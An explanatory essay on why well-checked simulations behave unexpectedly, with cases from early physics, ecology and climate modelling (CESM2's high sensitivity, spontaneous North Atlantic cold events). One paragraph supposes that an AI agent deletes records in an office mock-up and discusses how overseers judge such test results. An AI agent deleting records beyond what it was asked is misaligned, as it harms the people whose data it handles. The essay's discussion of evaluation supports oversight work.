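# When a faithful model of a system behaves unexpectedly, and what that means for AI oversight

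## What is a faithful model, and how can it surprise the people who built it?

A computer simulation is a program that works out, step by step, how a model behaves. It starts from a description of a system at one moment, calculates the system's state a moment later, and repeats the calculation from that new state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* lists astrophysics, climate science, economics and epidemiology among the many fields that use simulations. Most simulations represent something outside the computer, such as a storm or a forest, and scientists rely on them partly because the output agrees with what they already know about the real system. Sometimes a simulation that has passed its builders' checks does something they did not expect and cannot at first explain.

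One of the earliest simulations in physics did this. In 1953 Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam, working at Los Alamos with Mary Tsingou, who coded the problem and ran it, used the MANIAC computer to study how a solid settles into thermal equilibrium. Their solid was a single line of particles with springs between them. In one version, the acceleration of particle $n$ was

$$\ddot{x}_n = x_{n+1} - 2x_n + x_{n-1} + \alpha\left[(x_{n+1}-x_n)^2 - (x_n - x_{n-1})^2\right]$$

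where $x_n$ is the particle's displacement and $\alpha$ is a small number that makes the springs slightly irregular. If $\alpha$ is zero, the chain vibrates in a set of independent patterns, its normal modes, which never exchange energy. With a small $\alpha$ the team expected energy placed in the lowest mode to leak away until every mode held an equal share on average. The start of the run looked that way. Then, according to Dauxois, Peyrard and Ruffo, in *The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam "numerical experiment"*, the team left the program running by accident and came back to find the energy flowing home. After 157 periods of the lowest mode, all but 3% of it was back where it had begun. Lepri, Livi and Ruffo (2023), in *1953*, quote the original report's summary, which found "very little, if any, tendency toward equipartition of energy". A convincing explanation took more than ten years.

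### Targets, verification and validation

A model's target system is the part of the world that the modeller sets out to represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls it "a selected part or aspect of the world", and much depends on what the modeller selects. Fermi's group wanted to learn about a solid, and they kept the masses, the springs and the slight irregularity but only one of the three dimensions.

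Two kinds of checking connect a program to the system it models. The first, verification, checks that the program computes what its equations or rules specify, which means checking both the code and the arithmetic. A computer can't follow continuous equations exactly, so it moves in small steps of time and space, and modellers check whether the answer settles down as the steps shrink. They also test the program on special cases that someone has solved on paper, though people mostly simulate cases that nobody can solve that way. The equations for the Los Alamos chain conserve energy, so a drift in the total energy would also point to a numerical fault.

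Validation is checking the model's output against measurements of the target. Measurements are often scarce, which is a common reason for simulating, so modellers may have to test parts of a simulation against separate experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Wendy Parker's complaint that too much validation consists of setting output beside data, with little argument about what the resemblance shows. It also reports that Eric Winsberg doubts verification and validation can be cleanly separated. Modellers sometimes choose equations partly because the errors in them cancel errors in the numerical method. Agreement with measurements then supports the combination, but is little evidence for the equations or the method alone.

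### Three meanings of "faithful"

People call a model faithful for different reasons, and much confusion about surprises comes from running the reasons together.

A model can be faithful in three ways. First, its program may follow the intended rules. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) call such a program correct in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*. They write about agent-based models, which represent people, animals or firms individually and give each its own rules of behaviour, but the idea applies to any simulation. Second, the model's output may match the target system in the conditions that someone has checked. Weisberg (2004) calls this dynamical fidelity in *Who is a Modeler?*, and only the output has to match. A modeller might require, for example, that simulated animal numbers stay within ten of the actual count. Third, the model may be right for the right reasons,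 which is called representational fidelity and means that its inner workings match the causes at work in the target.

Two models of the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe show the difference between following a model's rules and matching its target. The old forests were patchy, with trees of different species and ages in the gaps between stands of thick beech, and ecologists wanted to know why. Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* describes a 1992 model by Christian Wissel that divides the forest into grid cells. Each cell passes from open ground to pioneer trees such as birch, then to mixed forest, then to mature beech, and back to open ground when the old beech dies. A programmer could code that cycle without error and still get nothing like a forest, because cells that started together would change in step forever, and cells that started at random would keep fluctuating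 at random.

Wissel added one more rule, based on observation. When an old beech falls, its neighbour to the north is suddenly exposed to full sun and often dies in the following years. With this rule, a random starting grid soon becomes patchy, as real forests were.

It does not follow that sunlight made the real patches. A later model, BEFORE, gives the trees height and crowns and lets storms blow down the tallest ones, and it also produces a mosaic. Storms are the main reason neighbouring patches develop in step in BEFORE, but Wissel's model has no storms. Since both models reproduce the mosaic, modellers cannot use it to tell which causes shaped the forest. To choose between mechanisms, they need a pattern that the mechanisms do not all produce. Weisberg gives an example from work on nomadic herders in north Cameroon, who negotiate with farmers for pasture. In one theory, herders weighed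 only the cost; in another, they remembered who had agreed and who had refused before. Real herders keep up ties across many villages, and only the theory with memory reproduced that.

Galán and colleagues note that an incorrect program may also be valid for some purposes, for instance if the error is in a part that hardly affects the output of interest. So "faithful model", without further qualification, will mean a model that matches its target in the conditions checked. This definition leaves open how the program produced the match and what it would do in untested conditions.

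### Why a correct program can still surprise

Someone can write every rule of a program and still not foresee what it will do. The standard example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives if two or three were. The rules cover only a single cell and its neighbours, yet five living cells in the right arrangement form a "glider", a pattern that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps.

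A glider is an example of emergent behaviour, a pattern in the whole system that isn't written into any rule and appears only when the parts interact. Standish (2018) argues in *On Complexity and Emergence* that the vocabulary of cells and neighbours has no word for a glider, so an observer has to coin one. The pattern is still emergent after the observer has named it and is no longer surprised by it.

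Even someone who knows a system's rules may have no quick way to work out what it will do. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, asks whether another five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, the R pentomino, grows for ever. It throws off gliders and debris in all directions, and the starting cells give no hint of when it will stop. People found out by running it, and it settles into a stable arrangement after 1,103 steps. Bedau calls a large-scale state weakly emergent when it can be derived from the system's rules and external conditions, but only by simulation. The emergence is weak because the rules and the starting cells still fix everything that happens. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. Conway showed that a universal computer can be built out of gliders in the Game of Life. Since no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary computer program will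 ever halt, none can tell whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle.

For any one result, "only by simulation" is hard to establish. For years nobody had a shorter route to the recurrence in the Los Alamos chain. Then Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal studied the moving shape of the chain, where others had tracked the energy in its modes. They found that the starting wave breaks up into solitons, pulses that keep their shape and speed and from time to time come back to their original positions together. Morikazu Toda later derived an estimate of the recurrence time,

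$$T_R \approx 0.76\,\frac{N^{5/2}}{\sqrt{a\alpha}}$$

for a chain of $N$ particles and a starting wave of amplitude $a$. A short cut had existed all along. Dauxois and colleagues think that the puzzle would probably not have lasted a decade if somebody had looked at the chain in ordinary space sooner, but physicists were used to thinking in modes. Some philosophers object on related grounds that weak emergence describes the limits of what people know and is no feature of the system itself, an objection that *Strengthening Weak Emergence* sets out to answer. The builder of a simulation can leave that dispute alone. Whether a short cut is missing from the mathematics or only from the literature, the builder has to run the program to find out what it does.

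Running a model may still not reveal why it behaves as it does. The run behind the famous Los Alamos graph took about 30,000 cycles for 32 particles, or nearly a million updates of a single particle, on a machine that performed about 10,000 operations a second. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys holds that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they are too fast and too complex for any individual or group to retrace. Saving every number does not help much. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a complete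 record of every molecule in a glass of water and asked how anyone would find turbulence or temperature in all that computer tape.

Opacity and weak emergence often occur together, but they are distinct. A patient person could follow the R pentomino through all 1,103 steps on squared paper, and its final size would still be weakly emergent. San Pedro adds in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees and depends on the observer, so a process can be more opaque to a newcomer than to an expert, and less opaque to the same expert a year later. Philosophers disagree about how far anyone may trust a result whose steps nobody can survey.

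Philosophers have also argued about whether simulations can surprise people in the way that experiments can. Mary Morgan held that they cannot. Emily Parke replied that modellers do not foresee everything their assumptions imply, and that they often use code other people wrote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adrian Currie defended a narrower version of Morgan's view, that only experiments give the surprise that comes from testing theory against the world. Parke seems right about the psychology, since the Los Alamos team was surprised by its own simulation. Currie's distinction still matters, because the team had learned something about its equations and would have needed further evidence to show that it was also true of solids.

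### Four readings of a surprise

When a simulation that has passed its checks does something strange, its builders can read the result in four ways.

- It may be an implementation error, a mismatch between what the program does and what its developer believes it does. A programmer means to loop through every agent, and the code covers only some of them.
- It may be an artefact, a result of a modelling choice that the developer wrongly took to be harmless. A striking pattern appears when the modeller divides space into square cells and disappears when the cells are hexagons.
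- It may be model-only behaviour, which truly follows from the model's assumptions but does not occur in the target. In the simplest equations for predators and prey, both populations rise and fall for ever.
- It may be real behaviour of the target. The same equations imply that a pause in fishing favours sharks, and records from Italian fish markets showed that sharks had increased during the First World War, when fishing dropped off.

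The definitions of error and artefact, and the examples of each, come from Galán and colleagues. In their account, whether something is an error depends on what the program's author intended, so a program that replaces 2 + 2 with 5 contains no error if its author wanted exactly that. To define artefacts, they distinguish core assumptions, which a modeller includes because they matter to the purpose of the model, from accessory assumptions, which the modeller includes only to make the program run. An artefact arises when an accessory assumption produces an important result and the developer believes that it does not. It stops being an artefact once someone notices that the assumption produces the result.

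Nobody can therefore classify a surprise from the code alone. On most computers, 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 comes out slightly below zero because they store decimal fractions only approximately. If the developer believes that the program does exact arithmetic, a result that depends on this tiny negative number is an implementation error. If the developer knew about the rounding and judged it harmless, the same result from the same code is an artefact. The investigator needs to know what the developer thought, which developers do not always write down.

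Errors are also hard to find. Galán and colleagues quote the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who reported that confirming a model's program was correct took substantially more work than writing it. They also cite Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein's warning that large-scale patterns in agent-based models often persist despite faults in the behaviour of individual agents. A bug can therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

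The line between model-only and real behaviour runs through the results of a single model in the case of the sharks. Umberto D'Ancona had noticed that the share of predators in the Adriatic rose during the war, when there was little fishing, and took the puzzle to the mathematician Vito Volterra. As Weisberg tells it, Volterra wrote two equations, for the number of prey $V$ and of predators $P$:

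$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ the death rate of the predators, $a$ the rate of capture and $b$ the rate at which captured prey turn into new predators. Averaged over time, the ratio of predators to prey is $rb/m$. Fishing lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so heavy fishing shifts the balance towards prey and a pause shifts it towards sharks, which nobody had expected.

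The equations also make both populations oscillate forever, and there is good reason to attribute this to the model, because it leaves out crowding. Adding a term that slows the growth of the prey as their numbers approach a limit makes the oscillations die away. The result about fishing is more robust. The ecologist Joan Roughgarden examined versions with crowding and versions in which predators eat their fill, and in each of them an intervention that harms both species raised the relative number of prey. This shows that the result does not depend on one convenient assumption, but not that the Adriatic worked this way. The case that it did can be no stronger than the market records, and the statistician Egon Pearson objected at the time that D'Ancona's figures ignored changes in fishing technique.

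The Los Alamos recurrence was also checked for artifacts. In the 1960s Nobuhiko Saito and his student Hajime Hirooka, who had never heard of the American work, simulated a similar chain in Japan. It failed to reach the equilibrium they expected, and Dauxois and colleagues relate that the two hesitated to publish for fear they had made mistakes. They published after finding that other people's programs gave similar results, which made a coding error an unlikely cause. The treatment of the chain's ends was not responsible either, since the solitons return both when the ends are fixed, as Fermi's group had them, and when they are joined in a loop, as Zabusky and Kruskal had them.

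The recurrence depends on the strength of the initial push. Somewhere between an amplitude of 1 and an amplitude of 10, a chain of 32 particles stops returning to its starting state and shares out its energy as Fermi had expected. Some physicists suspected early on that the recurrence was only temporary. *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics* (2022) reports that long runs by Tsingou and James Tuck in 1972 made that very unlikely, but later research has revived the idea in a different form. *Wave Turbulence and thermalization in one-dimensional chains* (2023) places the expected sharing of energy on timescales far longer than the first computers could reach. Lepri and colleagues attribute the delay to the chain's close resemblance to one that Toda solved exactly, which never shares its energy out. At low energy, the two chains are practically indistinguishable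 for a very long time. The recurrence is therefore a true consequence of the equations, but within limits of energy and time that the first team could not see. Finding out whether a crystal behaves the same way requires measurements on crystals, not another run of the program.

People who oversee AI systems face the same four readings, because they too judge a system partly by what it does in a simulation. Suppose that developers test an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer, in a mock-up of an office, and the agent deletes a set of records. The test software may have garbled the agent's instructions, which would be an implementation error. The deletion may be an artefact, set off by a detail that the testers considered incidental, such as an odd file name. Perhaps the agent does delete records in the circumstances of the test, but those circumstances never arise in a real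 office. The fourth possibility is that the agent would also delete a real customer's records. An overseer who chooses the wrong reading may hold back a sound system or release a dangerous one. When the simulation is itself a learned model, the four readings are harder to tell apart, because nobody wrote down its rules, and "error" needs a definition that does not rely on what a programmer intended.

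## What did climate scientists do when good models behaved unexpectedly?

A climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into grid cells, often about 100 kilometres across, and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Most clouds are much smaller than a cell, and no computer can follow every droplet, so modellers write approximate rules, called parameterizations, for what the clouds in a cell do on average. The rules contain numbers that nobody has measured exactly. Modellers adjust these numbers until the simulated climate agrees with observations, a process they call tuning.

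Researchers have studied two surprises from good climate models in unusual detail. One model matched the present climate but predicted much more warming than its predecessors had, and investigators traced this at least partly to an overlooked limit on ice crystals. In another model, the North Atlantic turned cold for more than a century without any change outside the climate system. Climate scientists have not settled whether this has ever happened in the real ocean.

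### A model that ran hot

In 2018 the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) released CESM2, the second version of its Community Earth System Model. One of the first numbers modellers calculate for a new model is its equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually results if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays at that level. For decades models had given values between 1.5 and 4.5°C (Snider, 2019, *NCAR’s new climate model is running hot*). CESM2 gave 5.3°C, 1.3°C more than the previous version.

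Little else about the model looked wrong. In *High Climate Sensitivity in the Community Earth System Model Version 2 (CESM2)*, Gettelman, Hannay and colleagues (2019) found that its simulations "compare very well to observations of present climate". Its clouds looked more realistic than its predecessor's, and it reproduced the warming of the twentieth century. CESM2 was therefore a faithful model, as checked against today's climate and that of the past 150 years.

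The developers had to adjust CESM2 to reproduce the past century's warming. Late in development, they switched to a new international emissions dataset with updated figures for aerosols, the fine particles released by burning fuel. Aerosols cool the planet, partly by making clouds reflect more sunlight. With the new figures, the simulated twentieth century did not warm enough. The developers traced the problem to the detailed way CESM2 handled aerosols and clouds, and they made the model less sensitive to aerosols until it matched the observed warming again. Those changes also affected how clouds responded to warming, and the climate sensitivity rose. Interim versions of CESM2 had included a land component that held the sensitivity down, which may be why the rise appeared so late.

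The developers had expected some increase in sensitivity, with good reason. Between about −38 and 0°C, a cloud can contain liquid droplets, ice crystals or both. As the climate warms, some of the ice gives way to liquid. Droplets tend to be smaller than crystals, so the same mass of water has more surface and reflects more sunlight, which limits the warming. A model with too much ice in its clouds overstates this effect. Many older models had that fault, and a field campaign over the Southern Ocean had recently found more liquid and less ice in the clouds there than scientists had thought. A model with more realistic clouds should therefore be somewhat more sensitive, but this did not explain the whole increase.

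Andrew Gettelman, who led the analysis, told Snider that the team was concerned about a possible fault but "even more worried that the model might be right". The team published its data and asked other scientists to look for anything broken.

### Why matching the past settled so little

A simple energy budget shows how a model can reproduce past warming and still have the wrong sensitivity. The budget is

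$$N = F - \lambda\,\Delta T$$

where $N$ is the rate at which the Earth is gaining heat, $F$ is the forcing (the push that greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences give to the budget) and $\Delta T$ is the warming so far. The factor $\lambda$ is the extra energy that the planet sheds to space for each degree of warming. Clouds that amplify warming make $\lambda$ smaller. When the planet has finished adjusting, $N$ is zero and the warming is $F/\lambda$. Doubling carbon dioxide adds a forcing of about 3.9 watts per square metre, so the climate sensitivity is $3.9/\lambda$.

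Suppose the planet has warmed by 1.0 K (1.0°C), is gaining heat at 0.8 watts per square metre, and has a total forcing of 3.0 watts per square metre from everything except aerosols. Aerosol forcing is hard to measure, so a modeller can pick a value of $\lambda$ and solve for the aerosol forcing that balances the energy budget.

| | Lower sensitivity | Higher sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ (W/m² per K) | 1.3 | 0.74 |
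| Total forcing needed, $N + \lambda\,\Delta T$ (W/m²) | 2.1 | 1.54 |
| Aerosol forcing needed (W/m²) | −0.9 | about −1.5 |
| Warming for doubled carbon dioxide (K) | 3.0 | 5.3 |

Both columns fit the same past. In the right-hand column, strong cooling from aerosols has been hiding a strong response to greenhouse gases, so the two columns will diverge if aerosol pollution falls while carbon dioxide keeps rising. The table is only an illustration, and CESM2's developers did not choose the model's sensitivity from one like it. But it shows why a good simulation of the twentieth century could not reassure them, and why they needed a test in which two large errors would not cancel.

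### What assessors did before anyone knew the cause

CESM2 was one of several hot models. At a meeting in Barcelona in March 2019, groups preparing simulations for the next Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report compared results and saw that quite a few of the new models might have sensitivities above 5°C. Sensitivities in the previous generation had ranged from 2.1 to 4.6°C.

That November, *Sensitive But Unclassified* (Gavin, 2019), a post on a climate scientists' blog, went through the possible explanations. The high sensitivity estimates might be correct, since better cloud physics could be bringing the models closer to the real climate. The hot models might instead share a new mistake, leave out a process that belonged with their new physics, or fit imperfect observations too closely. The standard experiment for calculating sensitivity might also be at fault.

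The new models as a group matched today's climate better than the old ones, but a model's overall skill had never shown a clear relation to its climate sensitivity. The warming since the nineteenth century and the evidence from ancient climates pointed to lower sensitivities than the hot models gave, roughly 2 to 4.5°C. Several things would have to be wrong at once for all of that evidence to be misleading. For example, estimates of the forcing during the last ice age would have to be off by a factor of two. Gavin thought this combination of errors unlikely, but he had found no new ingredient that all the hot models contained and the others lacked.

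One group had already found an artefact in the British model HadGEM3. The standard experiment kept ozone at fixed heights. Modellers calculate sensitivity from a run in which carbon dioxide quadruples, and in the hottest of these runs the planet warms by more than 10°C. As it warms, the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere rises, until ozone meant for the stratosphere lies beneath it. The misplaced ozone heats the boundary, which lets extra water vapour into the stratosphere, and the model warms by about 0.6°C too much. Fixed ozone causes little error in a climate like today's, which is presumably why it had become standard. A scientist commenting on the post added that the group had corrected the problem in the runs it submitted for comparison with other models.

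The IPCC had to decide how far to rely on the hot models before every group had finished its diagnosis, and while the cause of CESM2's high sensitivity was still unknown. Gavin thought that averaging all the models equally, or "one model, one vote", was a terrible idea, though nobody had shown that another scheme worked better. In its 2021 report, the IPCC based its estimate of climate sensitivity on the physics of individual feedbacks, the observed warming and evidence from past climates, rather than on the spread of the models. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. For its main projections of global temperature, it combined the model runs with observed warming and this assessed range. It also kept the hottest runs, and used high-warming models to explore outcomes that it considered unlikely but could not exclude.

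### The ice age as a test

The Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, provided an independent test of CESM2 because nobody had tuned the model to match it. Carbon dioxide was at about 190 parts per million, compared with roughly 280 in pre-industrial times, and ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe. Traces in ocean sediments suggest that the globe was about 5.6°C colder than in pre-industrial times, with a 95% range of 4.4 to 6.8°C. When Jiang Zhu and colleagues at NCAR ran CESM2 under ice-age conditions, it cooled by more than 11°C. The previous version of the model had come much closer to the evidence.

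An excess of that size was good evidence that the model was too sensitive, but it did not identify the faulty part. Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues looked for it by restoring the older cloud schemes one at a time (*LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2*, 2022). They ran each version of the model for 100 years in a pre-industrial climate and 100 years in an ice-age climate, then doubled carbon dioxide in runs with a simplified ocean. They did not retune the ice-age runs, so that any difference in cooling came from the scheme they had changed.

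| Cloud schemes in the model | Ice-age cooling (°C) | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All new, as in CESM2 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| All old | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| New, with old turbulence and shallow convection | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| New, with old ice formation | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| New, with old treatment of droplets and crystals | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| New, without the limit on ice crystals | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| New, with shorter time steps | 8.2 | 4.8 |
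| New, with both changes | 6.4 | 4.0 |

The top row differs from the 11°C and 5.3°C given earlier because these runs used a coarser grid and many of them stopped before the climate had fully settled. The important comparison is between rows. Restoring the old turbulence scheme made almost no difference, so the team could rule out the new one as the cause. Restoring either the old ice formation or the old treatment of droplets and crystals removed most of the excess cooling.

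The team found a limit in those parts of the code on the number of ice crystals a cloud could contain. CESM2's new scheme for forming crystals was supposed to make their number depend on temperature and on the aerosols around which ice grows, but the limit cancelled nearly all the crystals the scheme would have added. The scheme could still turn liquid and vapour into ice, but only by adding it to existing crystals. Removing the limit reduced the model's ice-age cooling to 6.9°C.

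The team's other change was to make the model update its droplets and crystals every 75 seconds instead of every 600. This had little effect on the simulated ice age but lowered the warming for doubled carbon dioxide from 6.1 to 4.8°C. With both changes, the warming fell to 4.0°C. The team also built a full version of the model, PaleoCalibr, which has a sensitivity of 3.9°C and still simulates twentieth-century warming well.

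In Galán and colleagues' terms, the limit looks like an implementation error, because the developers believed their new scheme was producing crystals and the program was discarding them. The long time step is better described as an artefact, because the developers knew about it and evidently thought it harmless. Shortening the step is the usual way to verify a simulation, and here it exposed a problem that years of comparison with the observed climate had not.

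PaleoCalibr also supports the energy-budget argument. Its aerosols affect clouds about 20% less than those in CESM2, and its climate sensitivity is more than a degree lower, yet both versions reproduce the past century. Zhu and colleagues had suspected that CESM2 responded too strongly to both aerosols and greenhouse gases, with the two errors offsetting each other.

It is less certain that the limit on ice crystals explains the released model's sensitivity. By suppressing ice, the limit happened to bring the balance of liquid and ice in the simulated clouds closer to what satellites observe, so removing it alone can make the clouds less realistic. Researchers later ran CESM2 with several treatments of ice formation, including one with no ice formation of this kind. Each time, they adjusted how fast crystals grow at the expense of droplets until the share of liquid matched satellite data.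 The clouds strongly amplified warming in every case. A later update to CESM2's cloud physics also removed the limit, and the overall cloud feedback hardly changed.

On that evidence, part of CESM2's high sensitivity came from a real improvement in its clouds, as its developers first thought. The ice-age result still holds because it does not depend on which line of code was responsible, and CESM2 also overestimated temperature changes in two warm periods of the distant past. There is good reason to think that 5.3°C is too high for the real planet, but weaker reason to think that the limit caused most of the excess. The NCAR team located two faults in the model, which some philosophers doubt anyone can do with a climate model, but had more trouble establishing how much each one mattered. To find them, the team also needed code that people could read and edit. An AI emulator trained on CESM2's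 output could have reproduced the effects of the limit without containing a line of code for it that anyone could remove.

### A cold century that nothing set off

Climate modellers also make control runs, in which greenhouse gases and other outside influences stay constant, to see how much the simulated climate varies on its own. Met Éireann, the Irish weather service, ran one for 1,125 simulated years with a model called EC-Earth, holding greenhouse gases and aerosols at their 1850 levels. About 390 years in, the region east of Greenland began to cool. The cold lasted more than a century and was about as severe as the Little Ice Age, when glaciers advanced across much of the Northern Hemisphere between roughly 1250 and 1850.

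Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues analysed the run in 2013. *Stochastic Atmospheric Forcing as a Cause of Greenland Climate Transitions* (Kleppin, Jochum and colleagues, 2015) summarises the Drijfhout team's explanation as follows.

1. By chance, the atmosphere went through a spell of frequent blocking, in which an area of high pressure stays put and diverts the usual westerly winds. The blocking lay over the eastern part of the subpolar gyre, the great loop of currents south of Greenland.
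2. Sea ice spread south in the Greenland Sea. Ice cuts the air off from the warmth of the ocean, so the air above it cooled and formed a high-pressure area of its own. Winds around this high brought more cold air from the north, and more ice formed.
3. Currents carried the surplus ice around the southern tip of Greenland. It melted and left a layer of fresh water on the Labrador Sea. Fresh water is lighter than salt water, so the surface stopped sinking, and the deep mixing that normally brings up heat shut down.
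4. The surface water, now exposed to cold air for longer, cooled further. Ice grew there too, and the high-pressure area strengthened and moved over the Labrador Sea.
5. With the high in its new position, the winds east of Greenland turned and blew from the south. They melted the ice, and the cold period ended about as abruptly as it had begun.

The National Oceanography Centre's *New generation of climate models capable of simulating abrupt climate change*, a press release from Drijfhout's institution, presented the event as a success that should raise confidence in climate predictions. This was premature, because the run shows that the model's equations allow such an event, but it counts in the model's favour only if real cold periods came about in the same way. Other researchers worried instead that the models were faulty, and nicknamed runs like this "ugly ducklings".

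### Checking for a numerical fault

Kleppin and colleagues studied a similar case in an American model, CCSM4, and tested it more directly. In a 1,000-year control run, Greenland cooled by about 3°C around year 326, warmed again around year 591 and cooled once more around year 721. The team restarted the run from several earlier points, each time with a tiny random change to the starting state. A fault tied to one moment in the calculation should not have reappeared in these new runs. Cold and warm shifts did appear again in several of them, at different times and sometimes with a different strength. Shifts that recur at irregular times suggest a climate with two fairly stable states, with random weather occasionally pushing it from one to the other.

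The sequence in CCSM4 also began with unusual pressure over the North Atlantic, but ocean currents played a larger part in what followed. Weaker winds slowed the gyre, which then carried less salt into the Labrador Sea. The surface water there became lighter and deep mixing stopped, which slowed the gyre further. Ice spread, and high pressure over the ice kept the winds weak for about 200 years.

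To test whether the weather was the trigger, the team ran experiments with only the ocean and sea ice. They started the ocean from the state of a different control run, which had no cold event, and applied winds and heat flows from the CCSM4 run that did have one. Ice grew in the four experiments that repeated a year of weather from before a rapid growth of ice, and shrank in the two that repeated a year from before a rapid loss. These results support the proposed cause, although repeating one unusual year for a decade or more forces the ocean more strongly than changeable weather would.

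The control run that had supplied the starting ocean used the same model and outside conditions, but its atmosphere had grid cells about half as wide. A modeller who considered the width of the cells harmless would have to call the cold events an artefact. However, the finer grid exaggerated the pressure differences across the North Atlantic that drive the winds, while the coarser grid's agreed well with measurements. The coarser run, though, made the surface of the western gyre and the Labrador Sea about 2°C too cold and slightly too fresh, and both errors make deep mixing easier to stop.

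Drijfhout's team had concluded that a model can produce an event like theirs only if its grid is fine enough to represent blocking. But the coarser version of CCSM4 produced events and the finer one did not, so a fine grid can't be a general requirement. The earliest case, which Hall and Stouffer described in 2001, came from an even coarser model. In their 15,000-year simulation under present-day conditions, temperatures near southern Greenland suddenly fell 6 to 10 standard deviations below their average, and the cold lasted 30 to 40 years. A persistent northwesterly wind had pushed cold, fresh water into the North Atlantic, and deep mixing had stopped.

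The events occurred in separately built models, so a coding mistake is unlikely to explain them all. In each case, random weather can start a cold period, but the explanations for what keeps it going differ, so the cases support each other less than their number suggests. Kleppin and colleagues knew of only five examples of spontaneous abrupt change in models that couple the ocean and atmosphere, and most up-to-date models had produced none.

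### Has the real Atlantic done the same?

Geologists can look for a cold period that spread like the simulated one and began without a volcanic eruption or a dimmer sun. The years in a control run don't correspond to historical dates, so the simulated event itself won't be in the geological record.

In *Was Common Era glacier expansion … triggered by unforced atmospheric cooling?*, van der Bilt, Born and Haaga (2019) propose a possible real example of unforced cooling. They used lake and sea-floor mud, glacial rubble and plants killed by advancing ice to show that glaciers around Greenland and Svalbard began to grow between about 650 and 950 CE. This was centuries before the Little Ice Age, when there was little volcanic activity and the sun was steady. Svalbard also cooled later than Greenland. An eruption or a weaker sun would have affected the whole region at once, whereas the cold in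 the EC-Earth run appeared first over southeastern Greenland and then spread towards Svalbard.

But the match is loose. Van der Bilt and colleagues put the delay between Greenland and Svalbard at 20 years or more, and most likely around 230. In the simulation, at most about 160 years passed between the start of the event and the end of its coldest phase. The real region also seems to have settled into a colder state, while the simulated one recovered. And records from the time suggest that the subpolar gyre was getting stronger, which fits poorly with CCSM4's explanation that a weakening gyre sustained the cold.

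The usual explanation for the Little Ice Age starts with volcanoes. According to Science Norway, a large eruption in 1257 and three smaller ones later that century shaded the Earth, and sea ice then prolonged the cold. This account relies on much the same sea-ice feedback as the spontaneous one but differs on what starts the cooling. The two are also compatible. One of the five examples that Kleppin and colleagues list came from a simpler climate model in which either random weather or a suitable change in sunlight could start a cold event.

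Some evidence suggests that the ocean was already unstable. *Destabilisation of the Subpolar North Atlantic prior to the Little Ice Age* (2022) reports signs that the region had lost resilience before 1260 and that the gyre later weakened, and proposes that it passed a tipping point. An ocean in that condition might have tipped without a large eruption, but an eruption could still have been the trigger. *Recurrent transitions to Little Ice Age-like climatic regimes over the Holocene* (2021) finds that no single process can explain all the similar cold periods of recent millennia. *Natural drivers of multidecadal Arctic sea ice variability over the last millennium* (2020) attributes up to a third of the decade-to-decade changes in Arctic sea ice over that period to outside influences such as eruptions. The rest could have internal causes, but variations over decades are weak evidence about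 a cold spell lasting a century.

Parts of the mechanism do seem to operate in the modern ocean. *Linkages between atmospheric blocking, sea ice export through Fram Strait and the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2016) connects frequent blocking in the early and middle 1960s with a build-up of Arctic ice. The ice later drained into the Atlantic and weakened deep mixing in the Labrador Sea in the 1970s, but no century of cold followed. Sea ice may also have mattered during the Little Ice Age, whatever started it. In *Winter amplification of the European Little Ice Age cooling by the subpolar gyre*, Moreno-Chamarro, Zanchettin and colleagues (2017) attribute Europe's exceptionally cold winters in that period partly to expanding sea ice.

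The closest match with CCSM4 comes from the much colder climate of the last ice age, when Greenland repeatedly warmed by 8 to 16°C in a short time and then cooled gradually. Climate scientists call these Dansgaard–Oeschger events. *The anatomy of past abrupt warmings recorded in Greenland ice* (2021) examined three runs of a low-resolution CCSM4 with carbon dioxide at 185, 200 and 210 parts per million, close to ice-age levels. Each run contained two spontaneous swings, and the transitions were consistent with those in Greenland's ice cores.

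This points to an explanation that Kleppin and colleagues had already raised. Their control run was supposed to represent 1850, but in several respects, including the temperature of the gyre, it was biased towards a glacial climate. The model may have been reproducing real North Atlantic behaviour in the wrong period. If so, its cold events are model-only behaviour for the nineteenth century but a fairly accurate picture of what the ocean did 40,000 years ago.

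## How were surprising results in molecular simulations settled?

The laws of statistical mechanics fix some features of a molecular simulation's output exactly, whatever the substance, so chemists can catch a faulty program without knowing how the real material behaves. Climate modellers mostly lack this kind of check. Such checks helped to end a seven-year dispute over whether a computer model of water has one liquid form or two. They could not show how many liquid forms real water has, and physicists were still arguing about that in September 2026.

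A molecular dynamics program stores the position and velocity of every atom. It calculates the force on each atom from the positions of its neighbours, moves all the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. A step typically covers about a femtosecond, so a billion steps add up to a microsecond. The formula for the forces is the model's main assumption. Chemists often fit it to measurements, because deriving it from quantum mechanics takes far more computing.

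### A slow decay that theory later explained

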